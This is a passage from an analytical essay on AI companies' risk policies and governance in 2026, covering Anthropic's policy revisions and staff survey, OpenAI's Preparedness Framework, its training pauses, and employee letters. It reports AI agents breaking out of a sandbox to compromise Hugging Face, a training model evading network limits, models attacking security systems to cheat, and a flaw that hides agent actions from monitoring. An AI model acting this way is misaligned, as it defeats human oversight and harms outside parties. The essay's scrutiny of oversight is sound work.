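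Staff have no formal part in changing the policy either. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. A company can therefore respond to a breach by changing the rule. Anthropic's (2026) update page lists several instances in the policy's first year when the company fell short of the letter of its own requirements. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it did not design some tests to establish the required safety margin between a model's measured ability and the danger level. It judged that these shortfalls had not made its models meaningfully less safe. The revised policy then extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

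Those changes may well have been sensible. Anthropic found that testing every three months left teams too little time to test thoroughly, and it thought the science was too immature to support a precise margin. But the changes resemble NASA's changes to its rule for cracked turbine blades, which each had a reason but together made the rule much weaker. Anthropic's employees are better placed than NASA's to notice this kind of gradual weakening, because the company publishes old versions of its policy and, for most revisions, a marked-up copy showing every change.

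### The survey of 16 employees

For its February risk report, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, but the model had reached the top of most of the company's tests. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that none of the participants believed the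 model met the threshold.

METR found this was inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question. After the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote an updated review on that assumption.

The answer scale was a more serious problem. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have chosen the lowest answer. Anthropic could then have truthfully reported that none of them expected it to, even though their average estimate was far from "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

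The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey began with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level out or in, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered each of these issues and the small sample minor, but the sample size does limit what the survey could detect. If one researcher in ten at Anthropic believed the model was ready, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

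Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. That could correct someone who had overstated the model's ability by mistake, but not someone who had understated it, so the process could only make the result more reassuring. At Marshall, Feynman had pressed the manager who avoided giving a number and left the engineers' answers alone. METR saw summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations and had no reason to think the company had strongly pressured anyone, but still worried that employees might feel less free to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

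METR also doubted that employees could answer well even with better questions. Its experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of such effects, particularly for a model they had barely used. It disputed the conclusion about risk drawn from the survey too, arguing that progress could become dangerously fast even if the model did not fully automate research. AI systems could run all the experiments, write all the code and analyse all the results while humans still chose the direction of research.

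Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the public having used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. An employee who trusted the rating in February was therefore right, but the report had not given her good enough reasons to trust it.

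Anthropic could veto the review's publication, which weakened it as a check. METR hopes to limit this power to redactions in future. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and the published review is plainly critical.

### What changed in the August report

Anthropic's second risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already described the risk as very low but higher than before.

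The step from "very low" to "low" is clearly an increase, but it could be a doubling or a hundredfold rise. Anthropic also disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its best released models and that it does not plan to release. Axios added that the company was not slowing development broadly.

The rating for automated research is harder to follow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, describes it as staying at "low", but with noticeably less conviction because the best tests no longer distinguish between models. February's summary table, however, had rated it "very low". This discrepancy may be partly because the February report used both terms, as METR quotes a passage from its main text that calls the risk "low for the time being". If a company uses the two terms interchangeably, staff can't tell whether a change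 of wording is a change in the risk.

The threshold for this threat had also moved. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In an example Anthropic gave later, better chips and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, or ninefold combined, and doubling the rate raises the yearly gain to 81-fold.

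On 8 July, a week before the end of the period covered by the August report, Anthropic revised the definition again. The threshold is now not crossed if the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. It admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

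Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported Anthropic's August assessment that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be. Under the July definition, research could become more than twice as fast as it would be without AI and still not cross the threshold, if other factors were slowing progress down. An employee reading the August findings might miss this and assume that the threshold is a doubling of speed.

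Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind after reading this one. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it rather alarming, and that the report had moderately improved his view of the company, provided Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

One of the disclosures concerned February's ratings. Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its filters against biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and it downgraded its February verdict as a result. The February report had listed real-time filters among the main protections against known chemical and biological weapons. Full access to that report would not have helped most employees, because Anthropic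 had not noticed the gap when it wrote the report. An engineer who worked on the contractors' system and had read the description of the filters might have spotted the mismatch and asked about it through the informal route.

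## OpenAI's risk thresholds and the pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. OpenAI still had a written rule to halt development of its most dangerous models, and that August it announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might be one of them. Between July and the end of September, OpenAI paused training twice, prepared a restricted release of Astra and held back its successor. OpenAI's employees could have predicted some of these decisions from its written policy.

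### High and Critical models

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two capability thresholds for each of the three kinds of dangerous ability the company tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
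| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help with making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
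| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would | Surpasses human research scientists, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High level, OpenAI must secure the model against theft and, for biology and cybersecurity, have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model with High cyber abilities could also cause harm on its own, so OpenAI must guard against that before using the model on a large scale internally.

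At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't contain that standard. A critic pointed this out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum site GreaterWrong, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Employees could therefore tell when work should stop but not what would allow it to start again, and the company could end a halt by writing the missing standard.

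### Who decides, and what staff can see

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. He also has to provide the resources for the safeguards, so one person controls both the risk tolerance and much of the safety budget.

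The advisory group has little independence from OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can act without it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. The board of directors is a stronger check because it can reverse decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and announce the change, so employees would hear about it. But the advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, and the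 framework doesn't require an announcement when this affects the result. Safeguards judged insufficient one year could therefore be approved the next because rivals had become more careless, and employees might not be told.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, covers smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for several risks and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it doesn't give those levels as numbers.

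The governance framework also commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that justification. For example, if OpenAI had accepted a risk because a model could not reach the internet, an engineer who had read the record and then discovered a connection would know that the justification no longer held.

Under the Preparedness Framework, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. The framework doesn't give them a right to see the chief executive's reasons for accepting or rejecting the recommendation. Employees can report possible violations and raise concerns about how OpenAI implements the framework. This is slightly broader than Anthropic's channel for noncompliance, but an employee who thinks the thresholds themselves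 are too high still has no clear way to challenge them.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox, an isolated environment for risky software, and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected them to stay inside the sandbox.

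OpenAI had anticipated this kind of failure. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could weaken the company's ability to control every other risk. But the framework requires protection against a misbehaving model for "large-scale internal deployment", and it is unclear whether a test counts as deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later acknowledged that the company's monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. An employee who had read the framework before July would have known about the danger but found no clear rule against running the test this way.

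Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately. The framework contains no trigger for a stop like this. In its August account, OpenAI described the decision as the company's own and didn't name the person who made it, so it is unclear whether the advisory group was involved.

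### The August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of test results. This time the company had a written threshold, so an employee with access to the results could have compared them with the definition of Critical and expected a halt.

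OpenAI then halted only part of its work. In the *Pacing* post of 18 August, it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work with Astra. But some training and testing of Astra continued, because it already met the new security requirements.

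Whether this complied with the Preparedness Framework depends on how strictly one reads it. On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had a complete Critical standard. A lenient reading would let each piece of work resume once OpenAI had specified adequate protections for it, which is close to what the company did. OpenAI could also argue that the rule didn't apply yet, because it had not confirmed Critical abilities, only failed to rule them out. That argument is weaker, since OpenAI says in the governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

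The threshold may not have caused the two-week pause. OpenAI gave both the breach and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down, but a later post said the pause followed the breach and was meant to secure its training systems. If the breach was the cause, the longest complete stop to deployment training that summer was a response to an accident, and employees could not have found the rule for it anywhere.

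Leaders were clearer about what would end the restrictions. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said teams would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" for as long as it took to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The restrictions therefore depended on meeting requirements rather than reaching a set date, and researchers could check much of their progress themselves. OpenAI required stronger isolation for code written by models, tighter network controls, and monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

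The restrictions also made part of the safety budget visible, because OpenAI described the delays to its frontier research as costly and moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. Alignment researchers could see from this that their work took priority over other research for those systems, which members of the Superalignment team could not have concluded from their refused requests for compute.

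OpenAI also planned to revise the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company presented this as part of a wider tightening of standards, not solely as a response to the breach. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said it was urgent both to improve safety practices and to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. These aims can conflict, because a company worried about its rivals' progress has a reason to keep its own pauses short.

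### Astra becomes the first Critical model

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. Four days later, its post *Path to Astra* (2026) formally designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first model to reach that level in any category. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

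OpenAI had substantial evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100% on a test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones, on which Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. The definition of Critical refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, so OpenAI still had to judge whether examples like these were enough, and it took the more cautious view.

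The decision to release Astra is harder to check. OpenAI had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it published two comparisons with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave each model extremely difficult tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests that simulated the original benchmark, and Astra never did.

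Both results are clear improvements, but neither shows that the remaining risk is small enough. If someone tried ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers that check requests and monitoring of risky accounts. The overall risk depends on how well these protections work together.

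How much a result of zero shows also depends on the number of tests. After 50 tests without an attempt, a true rate of nearly 6% would still be plausible. After 1,000, the highest plausible rate would be about 0.3%. To judge the evidence, an employee would need to know how many tests OpenAI had run and how closely they resembled Astra's ordinary work.

She could also ask what result OpenAI had required in advance. The Preparedness Framework calls for a way of measuring each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it to meet. If the company had decided in July that Astra must refuse 90% of such requests, 91.5% would be a pass, but a threshold chosen after seeing the result would have put no real limit on the release. *Path to Astra* gives the refusal rate without a threshold.

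There is also no sign that OpenAI published a revised framework before it designated Astra as Critical, although it had expected to. It explained which protections it considered necessary in the same post where it declared that Astra had them. Employees who worked on those safeguards may have seen the requirements earlier, but others had no public standard to compare the decision with.

OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, and then to more people doing defensive work through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users would get a more limited version. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. Leaders were evidently willing to annoy some customers to reduce the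 risk, though this doesn't show how much risk they would have accepted without the restrictions.

### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model in training got around its network restrictions through a configuration error, gained limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI's monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before staff shut it down.

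Only a month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing* post had explained what should happen in such a case. A likely violation of a critical security boundary would page the safety, security and research teams, who were "expected to pause" the activity unless they could conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model escaping its network restrictions would seem to be a violation of this kind.

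The run did not stop automatically as expected, and OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff may have assumed that a dangerous run would have stopped by itself. If so, the automatic system made the written rule less effective, because people took the lack of an automatic stop as evidence that the run was safe. A rule that any on-call employee must stop the run unless a named person cancels the alert would have made this mistake less likely.

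OpenAI then went well beyond stopping the one run and suspended training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. No published threshold called for a pause across so many projects, so employees could have known that the escaped model's run should stop but not that most of their colleagues' work would stop too. OpenAI's public explanations again don't identify who decided on the wider pause.

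OpenAI used the time to let teams of AI agents attack its own defences. After the Hugging Face breach, it had kept a few connections that let research systems record results and check users' identities. Business Standard reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that gave them this limited internet access. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it had better safeguards. The August security requirements had therefore been less protective than the company thought when it restarted its large run.

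METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found several vulnerabilities during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI reported that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

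### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned for October. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The Preparedness Framework didn't make this an automatic reason to withhold a model. OpenAI can argue in several ways that a model won't cause severe harm by itself, for example because it follows instructions reliably, or because monitoring would catch it if it didn't. A model that didn't follow instructions reliably might therefore still pass because of monitoring. But employees had some indication of how leaders would decide, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had said that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable, and had praised Astra for staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI would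 have found it hard to defend releasing a successor that didn't do so reliably.

The public explanation is much less specific than the reported test result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Unless employees know which standard the model missed and by how much, they can't predict what would allow its release or whether leaders would treat the next model the same way.

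### The safety-case proposal

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal document as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as they are in those industries.

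The proposal would change who can stop a training run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and each reviewer should have a veto. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, the chief executive can overrule the entire Safety Advisory Group.

If every reviewer has a veto, the most cautious reviewer's limit becomes the company's limit. If both managers in the pathogen example had a veto, the company would never accept a yearly risk above the stricter manager's limit of 1 in 10,000, as long as they agreed on the risk estimate. Knowing the strictest reviewer's limit would therefore give employees a more precise idea of the company's tolerance. The company could still raise its tolerance by replacing that reviewer, so employees would also need to know who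 appoints the reviewers.

The same guidelines would make senior research staff accountable for the safety case and any response to an incident, including in their performance reviews. This could matter a lot, because a research leader whose bonus depends only on finishing a model has little reason to delay it.

Another proposed rule would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would not have been enough on 20 September, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert but the run continued. The rule would also need to cover alerts that staff have acknowledged but not resolved.

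The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or public release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. They also include records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training must stop. Staff could easily check such limits if OpenAI published the numbers internally.

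By November, parts of the proposal had become requirements. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and that OpenAI can now cut off such jobs centrally. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations, so the group's role in any particular decision is uncertain.

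An employee can now check whether a job has an approved safety case, which is an improvement on guessing whether someone has considered the risk. To challenge the approval, she would also need to read the case and know what level of risk the reviewers accepted.

OpenAI's procedure for incidents is less open to this kind of check. The governance framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan under which employees can report an incident, response teams investigate its cause, and the company decides whether the law requires it to notify the authorities. OpenAI "may" also review the lessons learned. In the public document, OpenAI doesn't promise to show the findings to the employee who reported the incident, although she might be best able to spot an error in them.

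### Learning from experience

OpenAI defends this approach by arguing that nobody can write good rules for models that don't exist yet. It lists gradual release to wider groups of users among its possible safeguards, and it described the September guidelines as reflecting what it had learned so far. The events of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI's engineers had tightened the network controls after July, but it became clear how many flaws remained only when powerful agents attacked those controls in September. A detailed security standard written in 2025 would probably have missed most of those flaws.

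But gradual release is less relevant to the year's two main accidents, because one happened during a test and the other during training, before the public had access to the models involved. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in an experiment, yet it bore some of the harm that OpenAI learned from.

Waiting to learn from experience is also a poor way to manage the dangers covered by the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI includes a category only if its harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so it could learn its first serious lesson about these risks too late to use it. The company recognised this in April 2025 when it wrote that development should halt at the Critical level. Sixteen months later, when it received Astra's test results, it was still working out which protections would allow work to resume.

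## Staff and executives on acceptable risk, 2024 to 2026

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 alarmed researchers beyond OpenAI. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly, according to a New York Times report that The Irish Times republished. By mid-September, the leaders of all three companies had publicly backed a slower pace. But in November, employees were still telling reporters they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

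People who agree the risk is serious can still disagree about how likely a disaster is, how much risk is worth taking, and whether the company will keep its promises. These disagreements are easy to confuse because an employee might express any of them by saying a project is too dangerous.

### Three disagreements that look alike

NASA's engineers and managers disagreed about the probability of losing a shuttle, while the two managers in the pathogen example agreed on the probability but disagreed about the acceptable limit. People can set different limits because they differ in how they weigh the harm of a catastrophe against the benefits of success.

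Suppose Ruth and Daniel work at the same AI company and both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. Ruth thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad as success would be good. If success is worth 1 and *p* is the chance of catastrophe, she values going ahead at (1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 1 − 5*p*. This is positive if *p* is below 20%, so she wants to continue. Daniel thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad, because it would also deprive all later generations of a future. He values going ahead at 1 − 100*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 1%, so he wants to stop.

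| Chance of catastrophe | Ruth's value for going ahead | Daniel's value for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.5 (stop) | −29 (stop) |
| 10% | +0.5 (continue) | −9 (stop) |
| 5% | +0.75 (continue) | −4 (stop) |
| 0.5% | +0.98 (continue) | +0.5 (continue) |

They would agree about what to do only if the risk were above 20% or below 1%.

Distrust of executives can look like disagreement about the technology. Suppose everyone at a company agrees that the risk would be 10% without safeguards and 1% with the safeguards the company has promised. An employee who is 95% sure that the company will keep its promise puts the overall risk at about 1.5%, while a colleague who is 50% sure puts it at 5.5%. Their estimates differ almost fourfold only because they trust the executives to different degrees.

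Researchers can ask people separately how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, did something close to this when it surveyed national security leaders for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Sixty-one percent of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the limit they would accept for pushing on to maintain US leadership in AI. They weren't AI company employees, but a company could easily ask its own staff the same questions.

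### The July 2026 letter

The heads of AI companies have said for years that the risk from AI is serious. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as TIME reported. In 2026, Amodei and many other executives signed a longer letter with their employees.

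The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The signatories worried that AI could soon automate AI research and so accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing this work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

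The letter had support from management. The signatories included several of Anthropic's co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

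In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day. The list had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic had the most with 533, followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names from a letter that their executives had signed. Some may have feared their employers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

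Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces Andrew Trask's rough estimate of the share of staff who signed the letter. Trask divided the number of signatories by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for each company, and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The 90% or more who did not sign might have disagreed with the letter, but they might also not have seen it or not have wanted to sign anything.

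The signatories disagreed about how dangerous the situation was. Seventy of them left public comments on the list that akrolsmir copied. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought the most likely outcomes were good. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thought a careless attempt could do more harm than good. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

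The drafters had worded the letter so that all of these people could sign it. Mowshowitz thought they were right to leave the scale of the danger vague, because that let more people sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter was too soft. He pointed out that a reader could take a phrase like "emerging risks" to mean the recent hacking incidents when the person who signed meant human extinction. The letter is therefore good evidence that many staff and executives want a way to slow down, but it doesn't show how much risk they would accept in the meantime.

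Critics also suggested that the signatories wanted to advertise their products or keep out smaller competitors. Robert O'Callahan, a Google software engineer who signed, responded in a blog post, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He can vouch only for people he knows, but a hidden commercial motive is hard to reconcile with comments as blunt as Edwards-Appell's.

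Meta is the clearest case of a chief executive publicly disagreeing with senior staff. On the day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg criticised rival companies for discussion that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported. Meta's vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, also signed, though she called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and thought it might never be necessary.

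### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He was 27 and had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. He had signed the July letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatories, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

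Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He mainly faulted OpenAI's staff for how they judged the danger, writing that they "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He disagreed that this belief justified the risk.

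In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, which he believed was "trying its best", though he wrote that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

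Hubinger and Coxon appear to agree that the risk is very high, and may even agree on how much risk would be acceptable if there were only one AI company. They seem to disagree about whether a careful person or company makes things better by staying in the race to develop AI.

In the example above, Daniel wants everyone to stop because the risk is 10%. Now suppose his company could stop but its rivals would not. If stopping would lower the risk to 9.5%, because one fewer company would be racing, he should still want his company to stop. If stopping would raise the risk to 11%, because the most careless companies would then be in the lead, he should want his company to continue. Nobody can measure a difference of about a percentage point in the chance of catastrophe, so people at Anthropic who share Daniel's values and his estimate of 10% could reach opposite conclusions, and each side could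 sincerely think the other reckless.

Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said they keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. This was one person's impression, and he works at a company known for its concern about AI. If he is right, junior staff who think their executives underestimate the danger may be mistaken, but they may still be right to object to how much danger the executives accept.

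### What companies can do without their rivals

Executives have mostly said they would slow down if others did. At a staff meeting in the week of Coxon's resignation, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies, two people who attended told the New York Times. Six of the dozen employees interviewed for the article, which The Irish Times carried, said AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards.

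The companies had several reasons to hesitate to pause. Chinese start-ups had produced competitive models, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the companies also feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. Antitrust law is a reason to want the government involved, as the July letter requested, but it does not stop a company from pausing alone. "It is their company. They could just stop," said Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, in response to the letter.

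This is too simple if stopping alone would leave the overall danger unchanged or make it worse. But companies can't use competition to excuse every decision, because some precautions work even if nobody else takes them. OpenAI accepted the delay from its training pauses in 2026, and it did not need Anthropic's agreement to secure its own systems. A company can also move people and compute into safety work on its own. Mowshowitz argued that all the leading companies were investing far too little in alignment, and that each would gain from investing more even if its rivals did nothing.

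Some of the letter's signatories seem to have been thinking of such decisions. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety gets "momentary attention before it's right back to the race again", and wanted the industry to put more of its effort into safety research. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt that competition forced all the AI companies to do as little as possible about catastrophic risks. An executive who responds to such complaints by calling for international coordination has not addressed the part about the company's own safety budget.

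### Whether executives will keep their word

Distrust of executives predates the incidents of 2026. For a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, staff at Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to TIME, one person thought their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another worried that their company could not contain a highly capable AI system, though it thought one might arrive soon. A third, described as an expert with direct knowledge of one company's practices, believed the company was gaming its safety tests.

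Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said it was difficult to overstate some of these people's concern about how "the incentives for management translate into key decisions". Gladstone did not name the people or their companies. This protected them, but readers could not check the claims or tell whether several complaints concerned the same employer. TIME did not report how many of the 200 worked at AI companies. The interviews are early evidence that such worries existed, but they do not show how common the worries were.

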